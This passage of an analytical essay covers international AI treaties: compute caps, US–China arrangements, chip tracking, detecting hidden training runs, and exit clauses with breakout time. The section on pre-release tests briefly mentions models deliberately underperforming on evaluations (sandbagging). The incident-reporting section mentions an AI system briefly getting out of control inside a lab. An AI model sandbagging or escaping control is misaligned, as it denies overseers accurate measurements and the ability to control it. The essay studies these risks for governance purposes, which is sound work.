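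The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. At a realistic 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 16 H100s running together would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the cap.

Better algorithms could make models more capable without more computing power, so the treaty would also restrict some AI research. The United States and China would run it through an executive council that other powerful states could join. The coalition would use export controls on chips, sanctions and visa bans against outsiders, and would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

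Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist, and they suggest introducing it in stages.

| Arrangement | Status | What breaking it would mean | Who could ruin it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026 | Refusing to meet, or hiding a serious incident | A third country whose AI causes an incident that one side blames on the other |
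| Human involvement in military decisions | Announced by Bessent in November 2026 | Starting a major operation with no human decision | Russia, or another military power that automates faster |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, since 2024 | Publishing no framework, or releasing a model that exceeds the company's own threshold | Strong developers that never signed, such as DeepSeek |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Proposed | Passing a limit without adequate safeguards | Any leading lab |
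| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Draft | Training above the cap, hiding chips or doing banned research | The United States or China at once, and later any state with enough chips |

### Who would pay for restraint

If a developer stops, it loses revenue and falls behind its competitors, and its country may lose economic growth and military strength. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead, forgo useful AI and hurt financial markets. The benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, would go to every country, including those that gave up nothing.

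As with climate change, countries have reason to stay out of a treaty on AI, but the temptation is considerably larger. Staying out of a climate treaty mainly saves a country money and wins it some business from the members, while staying out of an AI treaty could let it overtake them, perhaps militarily.

AI work could also move to outsiders faster than steel production can. Companies that can't get enough chips at home can rent computing power in another country. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. If a cap had few members, American labs could also rent computing power abroad. Users can switch even more easily, because if one model refuses a request, they can try another within minutes.

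Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would need perhaps a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025, and they cover the time needed to reach the point where the leader stopped, not the time needed to build superintelligence. Still, they suggest that China's participation matters much more than any other outsider's.

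### Would any major power sign?

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that no major AI power has an incentive to push for a treaty that the others could accept. The United States can regulate its own labs without one, and most of what it wants from other countries concerns other subjects. A Chinese-led treaty would fail without American support, because countries that want American chips and models won't risk offending Washington. Both powers increasingly treat their best models as strategic secrets, which makes inspections harder for them to accept. Middle powers such as Britain have little leverage over either.

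Leicht adds that governments disagree about how important AI is, and that their views will change faster than diplomats can negotiate. A compromise reached when ministers worried about deepfakes may be useless once they start worrying about weapons. Leicht therefore expects narrow deals in response to crises. In this account, the naval powers signed the Washington treaty only once Britain could no longer afford the arms race and the Americans had little need for more ships.

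Leicht wrote before the 2026 summits, but they fit the argument quite well because they produced narrow bilateral understandings and no limits. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that Washington needs little from others. American law can't restrain Chinese labs, and Bessent already complains of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If the danger grows, the United States will want limits on those labs that only Beijing can impose.

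The main reply to Leicht is that a shared catastrophic risk changes the payoffs. Scher and colleagues note that societies guard against far smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences said that if AI comes to outperform humans at everything, the chance of an extremely bad outcome is at least 10 percent.

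The two-state game from the start shows what such a risk can do. Suppose that if either state races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that costs each of them 30. Subtracting the expected loss, 30p, gives state A these payoffs:

| | B restrains itself, p = 1% | B races, p = 1% | B restrains itself, p = 10% | B races, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3 | −0.3 | 3 | −3 |
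| **A races** | 4.7 | 0.7 | 2 | −2 |

At a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, A does better by racing whatever B does. At 10 percent, A prefers restraint as long as B also holds back, so an agreement is self-enforcing even in a single round. This is true whenever 30p exceeds 2, which means a risk above about 6.7 percent. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, because A's restraint alone would not prevent the catastrophe. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side will stop if it is confident that the other has stopped, and that confidence depends on verification.

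Both governments also have to believe in the risk. If Washington puts it at 10 percent and Beijing at 1 percent, China races and so does the United States. This example puts numbers on Leicht's point about disagreement. Believing in the risk isn't enough either. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25 percent. Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him, which is the rational choice in the last column of the table.

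Another assumption of the model is that a state's own racing is as dangerous as its rival's. A government that trusts its own labs more may think that winning makes everyone safer. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and anyone who believes that may see a higher risk as a reason to go faster. The reply to Leicht is correct about what could make a treaty hold, but there is little sign yet that either government sees the payoffs that way.

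### Fewer countries matter than in climate

The six largest emitters of greenhouse gases, counting the European Union as one, produce roughly three-fifths of the world total, so a deal among all six would still leave out about two-fifths of emissions. Most leading AI developers, by contrast, are in two countries. A few others matter because they supply chips or the equipment to make them. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, South Korea supplies much of their memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A compute cap could therefore start with perhaps half a dozen governments. The coalition model in which only three of a hundred countries join is much less discouraging when only a few are needed.

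A climate treaty can tolerate small outsiders, because a country with 1 percent of emissions can undo only a little of what the others achieve. With AI, a single developer outside the treaty could build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build. Only a few governments are needed at the start, but many more must eventually stay within the limits, and that number will grow if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

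An AI coalition could refuse to sell outsiders the chips they need, an advantage that Kyoto lacked. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members worked in a similar way. The threat is strongest if the United States and China make it together. At present the United States uses chip controls against China, and the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy is the second-tier H200. Bessent says these companies are ordering few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry, which he believes is many years behind.

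In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). If China succeeds, countries that an American-led coalition cuts off will have another supplier.

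## Whether cheating on an AI agreement could be detected

How easily the parties to an AI agreement could detect cheating depends on the rule being broken. A large training run is easier to detect than a concealed accident because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. A company that conceals an AI accident may leave no evidence except computer logs and what a few employees know.

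| Rule | What a violation leaves behind | What outsiders can see alone | What they need cooperation to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Chips, power use, buildings, staff | Large sites and much of the chip trade | What the chips are doing |
| Ban on certain training methods | Code, data, staff who know | Very little, apart from what spies and defectors learn | The code, or samples of the work |
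| Tests before release | Test records and the model itself | How a public model behaves | Whether the tests were genuine and used the right model |
| Incident reporting | Logs, witnesses, sometimes damage | Incidents that harm outsiders | Incidents inside a company or an army |
| Limits on use | The system's outputs and actions | Public uses and some military effects | What a private system does and who approved it |

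*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. It expects verification for AI weapons to remain limited even then.

### Finding the chips

To check a compute cap, inspectors have to find every large group of chips and then determine what each group is being used for. Unilateral monitoring helps mainly with finding the chips. Chips turn electricity into heat, so data centres need cooling equipment, which is mostly what distinguishes them from other buildings when seen from above.

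According to Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size, while a site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel. They cite a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

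The table below assumes, as before, that each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Chips | Power | Appearance from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large data centre | 6 hours | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually recognisable | 2 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital or hotel | 23 days | 63 years |
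| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 630 years |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. A state would need more than 60,000 chips to break the higher limit within a year, and that many chips are hard to hide. It could break the lower limit in just over three weeks with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building.

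Sites of every size are harder to detect when their owners try to conceal them. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out the existence of deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database concentrates on large, recent sites, mainly in the United States, so most of the rest is probably not secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several layers of verification.

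Counting chips may work better than looking for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour it because few companies make the chips and because many small data centres can increasingly train a model together. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden project, but it is not evidence that one exists. If an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, investigators would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

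The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much China could hide under Plan A, its proposal for a verified deal between the United States and China. According to the estimate quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence, if China began diverting chips a year before the deal and both sides acted competently. The forecasters see a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside this range. They report that members of their team had different intuitions and that they remain very uncertain.

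### Working out what the chips are doing

The naval powers of the 1920s could watch a battleship being built and knew what it was for. A large data centre is about as conspicuous, but, as with Biopreparat's drug factories, its purpose is much less obvious from outside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much.

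Inspectors enforcing a compute cap mainly have to distinguish training a model from running a finished one, which is called inference. Power use is one clue, because it rises and falls in a steady rhythm during training but not during inference. The rhythm arises because thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's power supply could detect AI training. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it detected at least 87 percent of runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale training, that disguise also required roughly two to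 four times as much computing power for the same result.

These figures are impressive, but they come from simulated power readings, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. Even a low false-alarm rate causes trouble when inspectors watch many sites. Suppose they meter 1,000 sites and one of them is cheating. Each day they would have at least an 87 percent chance of catching it, but would also expect about one false alarm from the other 999. An alarm would be about as likely to be false as true, so they would need to look inside the site before accusing anyone.

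Inspectors could also look for signs of training in readings from the chips, such as power and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report 98.2 percent accuracy in recognising training from such signals. Kimpson and colleagues note that accuracy drops to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest cases when the operator disguises the work. The method also requires inspectors to trust chips that the operator controls.

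All of these methods need cooperation, because someone has to install the meter or hand over the readings. They also give no information about sites that inspectors don't know exist. If inspectors knew of only half the places where a state might train a model, and the state was equally likely to use any of them, an 87 percent detection rate at known sites would mean an overall detection rate of about 44 percent.

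### Rules that leave fewer traces

A ban on certain training methods is harder to check than a cap, because a permitted run and a forbidden one can use the same chips and amount of power. Inspectors would have to see the code or data, or have someone they trust repeat part of the work and compare the results. A few researchers working on a new algorithm leave much less evidence than a data centre, and Scher and colleagues rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their treaty's restrictions on research.

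Pre-release tests are harder to check than they look. Anyone can try out a public model, but a company or government can use a model internally for months before the public sees it. Scher and Thiergart describe three further difficulties: inspectors must be sure they are testing the right model, neither side should be able to steal the other's secrets during the test, and the test has to measure what it is supposed to. Some chips can help with the first two by running the test in a sealed environment that accepts only code both sides have approved, though existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. The third is a scientific problem that inspectors can't solve by getting more access. A model might also perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

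Cheating on an incident-reporting agreement means failing to report an incident. Other governments would notice if an AI system attacked their hospitals, but not if one briefly got out of control inside a foreign laboratory. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two countries proposed their incident channel for threats to national security. Neither could easily tell whether the other had withheld something. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Foreign scientists could map the victims of anthrax from the Soviet laboratory at Sverdlovsk, but an AI incident that harms nobody may leave only logs that the company controls.

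Limits on how AI is used vary most in how easily violations can be detected. Journalists and researchers can test whether a public chatbot refuses to help with a weapon, but they can't test a military system, and a film of an air strike doesn't show whether an officer or software chose the target. To check the promise Scott Bessent described about human involvement in military operations, each country would need access to the other's command systems, which neither is likely to grant.

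### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper, discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. According to the paper, some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others. The three approaches correspond roughly to methods that other studies examine in more detail.

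Oversight by people, such as inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers, is the most mature of the three ways to detect cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, and the three that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) need the least preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. They are therefore more likely to expose cheating that takes thousands of employees, as Biopreparat did, than cheating that takes twenty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard assurance levels for what an audit can and can't conclude, but notes that this would first require many more qualified auditors.

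Cryptographic proofs let one party run an agreed check on its private data and show that the result is genuine without revealing the data, as Lawfare explains. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's contents. That is true of some computations, but the AI Futures Project still lists privacy-preserving audits of AI among the technologies it wants developed (*Plan A*). A proof also can't show that no undeclared computation took place, only that a declared one did, so inspectors still have to account for the chips not used for the declared computation.

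Infrastructure methods build verification into data centres, with power meters, devices on network cables or security features in the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that record a hash of all the data entering or leaving a site. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and changing the data would change the code. An auditor could demand the original data for a chosen moment, and a secure facility would check that it matched the hash and followed the rules. This is still a design. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around most technical layers until researchers have made much more progress on them. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in under two years, but thought most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

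Nuclear arms control gives some reason for optimism about the long run. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, although some earlier, weaker systems missed serious violations. But only a few attempts to cheat are known, and the record leaves out any that went undetected. The first inspection system for AI would probably resemble the earlier, weaker nuclear systems more than the strongest ones.

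### What else inspectors might learn

The transparency–security trade-off is unusually severe for AI because inspectors looking for violations in a data centre might also gain access to its secrets. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A naval inspector who toured a battleship, by contrast, might learn its weaknesses but wouldn't acquire the ship. The data centre may also hold new algorithms, customers' data and work for an army or intelligence agency.

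Verification methods that reveal less about a model tend to let inspectors check less. A power meter outside the building exposes almost nothing about the model, but it can't show which training method the operator is using. An inspector who reads the code could identify the method but would also learn the algorithms. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* recommends that the parties agree on a few narrow claims to check and withhold everything else.

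Sampling also limits how much a state has to reveal. Suppose that 1 percent of a site's records contain a violation and that an auditor would recognise one on seeing it. If the auditor checks n records chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If 1 percent of a site's records show a violation, an auditor who checks 300 records at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, whether the site has ten thousand records or a billion. This holds only if the operator cannot predict which records the auditor will choose and cannot keep activity out of the records.

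Somebody still has to examine the sample, and Harack and colleagues suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Computers there would check the sample and report only whether the rules had been kept. The data centre would have to be built with some care, since each side would suspect the other of tampering with the equipment. The same suspicion applies to security features inside chips. China has little reason to rely on a feature designed by an American company, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the most serious problems with this approach. They think it may be easier for both sides to trust separate devices that they have examined together.

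Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips and physically restrict how fast data can move between the groups. The connections would be fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for efficient large-scale training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to code, so models would stay private.

Military sites would still be hard to monitor. If an agreement exempted them, other parties would worry about what was happening there, but including them would put foreign equipment beside some of a country's most sensitive work. The nuclear deal with Iran mostly left military bases alone for similar reasons. Doing the same in an AI agreement would be riskier, because a data centre on a base could carry out an entire training run, not just one step towards a weapon.

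### How better algorithms weaken a compute cap

Better algorithms and training data let a developer achieve more with each operation that a compute cap allows. If the same level of ability requires a times less computing power every year, the number of chips needed to reach it in a given time after t years is

N(t) = N(0)/aᵗ.

Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 10,000 chips eight months, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. (All three numbers are invented.) In two years, about 1,100 chips could train it in the same time, and in four years about 120 could. Satellites could probably have spotted the violation when it took 10,000 chips, but 120 would fit in an ordinary building, and faster chips would reduce the number needed further.

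If the parties left the cap where it was, permitted models would become steadily more capable. The parties could lower the cap each year to offset this, but they would then have to monitor many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Restricting research could slow this process, but a research ban is hard to verify. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would still rely mostly on restricting research. The parties would hold back new algorithms and let computing power grow, because a secret project can copy ideas from the rest of the world but not chips. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, objects that this would leave huge numbers of chips available for a race if the agreement broke down. The AI Futures Project concedes that a version based mainly on limiting computing power would be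 easier to enforce.

### Would a small hidden project matter?

Optimists point out that large-scale AI is unusually visible for a digital technology, because it depends on specialised chips from a few suppliers and its biggest sites use as much power as a city. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. They estimate that verification equipment would cost perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre, and say that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

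Sceptics can reply that the remaining 1 percent of 20.2 million chips is still about 200,000. If each matched an H100, together they could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. The most important step might also be a new algorithm or a training method that needs few chips, or it might take place in a data centre used mostly for ordinary business. Cheating would then be harder to detect, as it was with Soviet biology compared with Japanese shipbuilding.

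Much of this disagreement stems from different views of why a hidden project would be dangerous. If the danger is that a cheater might overtake everyone else, a project with 1 percent of the world's computing power is not very alarming as long as the others keep developing their own models. If any model above a certain level could cause a catastrophe, a hidden project with enough chips to reach that level is dangerous even if larger projects exist. A treaty like Scher and colleagues' is meant to prevent the second danger, so it needs much stricter verification than one meant to preserve a balance between the United States and China.

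For now, cheating that involves very large training runs could probably be detected, at least if both governments admit inspectors and start tracking chips. Without that cooperation, each could find most of the other's big data centres but would know little about what happened inside them. Violations of a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, or of a ban on particular methods, are probably already too hard to detect reliably. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and propose monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s, but inspectors would first have to find any undeclared ones.

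## How rapid AI progress strains agreements and their exit clauses

An AI agreement between two states might collapse if one gained strength too fast, even if they could verify each other's compliance perfectly. In the model applied to the Washington Naval Treaty, a declining state keeps a deal only if its rival can compensate it for that decline. With the numbers used there, the rising state can compensate for a first-year fall of up to about 0.044 in the other's share. A total fall of 0.3 breaks the deal if it happens over five years, but not if it happens over ten.

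Renegotiating more often wouldn't help. If the two states met every quarter, the rising state would have only a quarter's worth of benefits to hand over at each meeting, so the declining state could tolerate a fall of about 0.011 each time, which is still roughly 0.044 a year.

### How fast the balance is moving

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Finke assumes seven months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire says six to eight. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says a nine-month gap may open up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the performance gap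 at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is state media, but its figure is compatible with a lag of several months.

A lead measured in months also becomes a larger capability gap as progress speeds up. If models gain 10 points a year on some index, a seven-month lead equals about 6 points, but if they start gaining 20 points a year, it equals about 12. China could then lose relative strength while staying seven months behind.

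The lead partly depends on who gets the chips. According to McGuire, China is keeping up by relying more on American technology. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. They find that the amount added each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, around 60 percent of all capacity ever added arrived in the past twelve months, so gaining or losing access to chips for a single year would greatly change a country's share.

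The most dramatic recent figure is for pretraining loss, the logarithm of the perplexity measure described earlier, calculated before a model goes through reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's results in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analysed those results for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity used to fall by 2 percent a year and now falls by 14 percent.

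This does not mean that AI is improving seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes OpenAI's progress in that time almost entirely to later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since noted that two broad capability measures don't show the break in the trend. Progress may still have sped up in other ways. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, but that acceleration came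 from reasoning models and predates most of the drop in loss.

The break may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed gains all at once. If so, the pace should slow again.

The loss figures show that a change in trend can stay hidden from other governments for months. The trend broke in about February, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until late November. For about nine months, other governments could test the company's released models but, unless they had spies inside, could not see this change. Because the figures come from one American company, they can't show whether the United States is pulling away from China.

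The price of using AI affects a different group of states, those that could never afford to develop it themselves. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, at 66 percent a quarter, so the same performance costs about a twelfth as much seven months later. A commenter on the article suggests that some of the decline may reflect companies selling AI at a loss.

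As models become cheaper to use, any particular ability spreads quickly, so the first state to have it keeps its advantage only briefly. But these prices are for running finished models, and they are a poor guide to who can train the next one, because a country that can afford to use last year's best model may still be unable to build a better one.

### A five-year term with four months' notice

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke considers when the parties to a compute cap should be allowed to relax it. Finke examines the exit terms of the START, ABM and Washington naval treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the later treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. Finke then imagines a cap signed by China and the members of NATO, with at least one weaker but capable country outside it, and rates seven approaches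 to relaxing it.

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents for a time | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
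| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be agreed later | – | – | High | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgment, and some are generous. An incident-free record is hard to verify if companies can conceal incidents. Finke also notes that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and that a safe record under the cap is little evidence of what would happen above it.

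Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for tracking the danger, but researchers don't agree on how much progress would be enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement with the cap in force from the start, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the cap. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This follows the 1985 ozone convention, which committed its parties to research before they had agreed on any limits.

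A party could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just acquired enough chips to train a model at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but the fastest completed so far took around four. A member that gave notice as soon as construction began would therefore be free to resume training just as the quickest outsider finished building.

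No government reacts immediately. Suppose a member needs three months to notice an outsider's construction and decide to leave, and is free of the agreement in month seven. If the outsider takes a year to build, the member still has five months before construction finishes. If the outsider takes four months, it has already been training for three months by the time the member is free.

### Notice and breakout time

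Finke's four-month notice period is meant to be short enough for a member to leave in time to respond to an outsider. But a member that stays wants a longer warning before another leaves.

Suppose two equally skilled states have agreed on a cap. One prepares in secret, without breaking the cap, and then gives notice of withdrawal. It needs four months of training above the cap to gain a decisive capability, so its breakout time is four months. The other state is unprepared and needs six months to get ready, which the treaty allows during the notice period. It then needs the same four months of training, which the treaty forbids until the notice period ends.

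| Notice period | Leaver's head start if it respects the cap during notice | Leaver's head start if it secretly starts training at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months |

With four months' notice, the state that leaves starts training in month four and finishes in month eight. The other state is ready to start training in month six and finishes in month ten, two months later. Notice removes the head start only if it lasts at least as long as the other state's preparations. If those include building a data centre, they could take from four months to a year, so four months' notice would be long enough only in the fastest case.

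The last column shows why a long notice period also needs good verification. A leaver that cheats from the first day finishes in month four, regardless of the notice period. If the other state complies for the full year, it finishes in month 16. The treaty could let the other state resume training as soon as it caught the leaver cheating, but it would have to catch the leaver within six months to limit the head start to six months.

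Short notice can also start a race before anyone has decided to leave. With two months' notice, whoever leaves first gains four months on an unprepared rival, so a state that suspects the other of planning to leave has a reason to go first. Six months' notice removes that reason, although both states would probably still train as fast as they could once the treaty ended. A state could protect itself by keeping a data centre ready, but that would shorten its own breakout time and make the other side more nervous.

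### Remedies and what they cost

A longer notice period for withdrawal protects the members that stay, but it also delays a member that needs to respond to an outsider. A treaty could set a short notice period for departures prompted by outsiders and a longer one for all others. But under the usual clause the leaving state judges its own reasons, so any state that wanted to leave quickly could claim that an outsider had prompted it.

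Raising the cap in small steps would reduce what a party could gain by leaving at any one stage. Finke favours gradual increases, and OpenAI's proposed limits for AI labs would also rise in stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the condition for crossing each limit as a milestone in the labs' ability to understand and monitor AI. Somebody would have to decide when the labs had reached each milestone. A leading developer would have an interest in saying they had, while a rival hoping to catch up would have an interest in denying it. Raising the limit on a fixed date would avoid this dispute but let developers stockpile chips and prepare for the increase.

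The parties could instead lower the cap on a schedule to offset better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If it halves every eight months, a run at an unchanged cap could achieve as much at the end of Finke's five years as a run about 180 times larger could at the beginning, or about 1,000 times larger if it halves every six months. To offset even the slower rate over five years, parties to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would have to lower its limit from 10²⁴ to about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The draft doesn't require approval for runs that small.

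A schedule written in advance would have to be based on one of these rates, and their projections differ almost sixfold after five years. The draft treaty's ban on some research should slow the improvement, but nobody knows by how much. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds later, with only a few states having to agree. This makes the treaty quicker to adjust but gives the United States and China most of the control over everyone else's limits.

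Leaving out the withdrawal clause is a more drastic remedy. Finke recommends it if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is an odd example because it had a withdrawal clause and ended when Japan used it. Its strength was that nobody could leave before the end of 1936, which supports a fixed minimum term.

Without an exit clause, a party might still try to leave under the rule that covers fundamental changes of circumstances. Finke thinks the rule could apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But it covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and the negotiators of an AI treaty would almost certainly have discussed outsiders at length. A state that believed itself in danger and had no lawful way to leave might cheat.

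The last remedy is a technical system in which each party holds a key that the other's AI chips need to keep running. Either party could stop the other's training by withholding its key. If a party left, its breakout time would include the time it needed to unlock or replace its chips. In the example above, if that took a year, the state caught unprepared would have ample time to catch up. Finke hopes such a system will exist but assumes it won't.

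Such keys would also give each government power over much of the other's economy if the same chips ran hospitals, banks and factories. A party could threaten to use its key in an unrelated dispute, and a hacker who stole the key could make the same threat. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China, so it would have more to lose from a shutdown. The system would not cover hidden chips without locks.

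### Can an agreement slow the shift that threatens it?

A cap that covers both leading countries would slow the growth of their AI abilities and make it harder for either to overtake the other quickly. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI systems can do AI research themselves, because they fear that such systems could produce much stronger ones within months or a few years. A shift that fast could be over before a four-month notice period expired, so an agreement would work more easily if countries signed it before AI systems could do this research.

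But the cap would itself shift the balance, because the leader would have to stop first while a competitor seven months behind could keep going until it reached the same limit. Both governments could foresee the loss of the American lead, though, and bargain over it before signing. Without an agreement, neither can predict how far ahead the other might get.

An agreement can also set up a sudden jump in AI capabilities later. Suppose a treaty limited training but let countries keep buying chips to run existing models. If the computing power added each year kept growing 2.5-fold annually, it would be almost a hundred times larger after five years. A party that left then could train far more powerful models than it could have at the start. That growth rate may not last, but even half of it would leave a large jump. OpenAI's recent progress may be a small example, if gw is right that two years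 of delayed improvements arrived together. The danger is greatest if the limit on training ends all at once, and smaller if the parties raise it in steps or also limit the supply of chips.

### Elections

American presidents serve four-year terms, so any five-year agreement would include at least one inauguration. Trump gave notice of the second US exit from the Paris Agreement a week after taking office. If a president did the same under Finke's terms, the United States would leave by the end of May. Other parties would know this during the campaign and might begin preparing for an exit before the vote, especially if one candidate had promised to leave.

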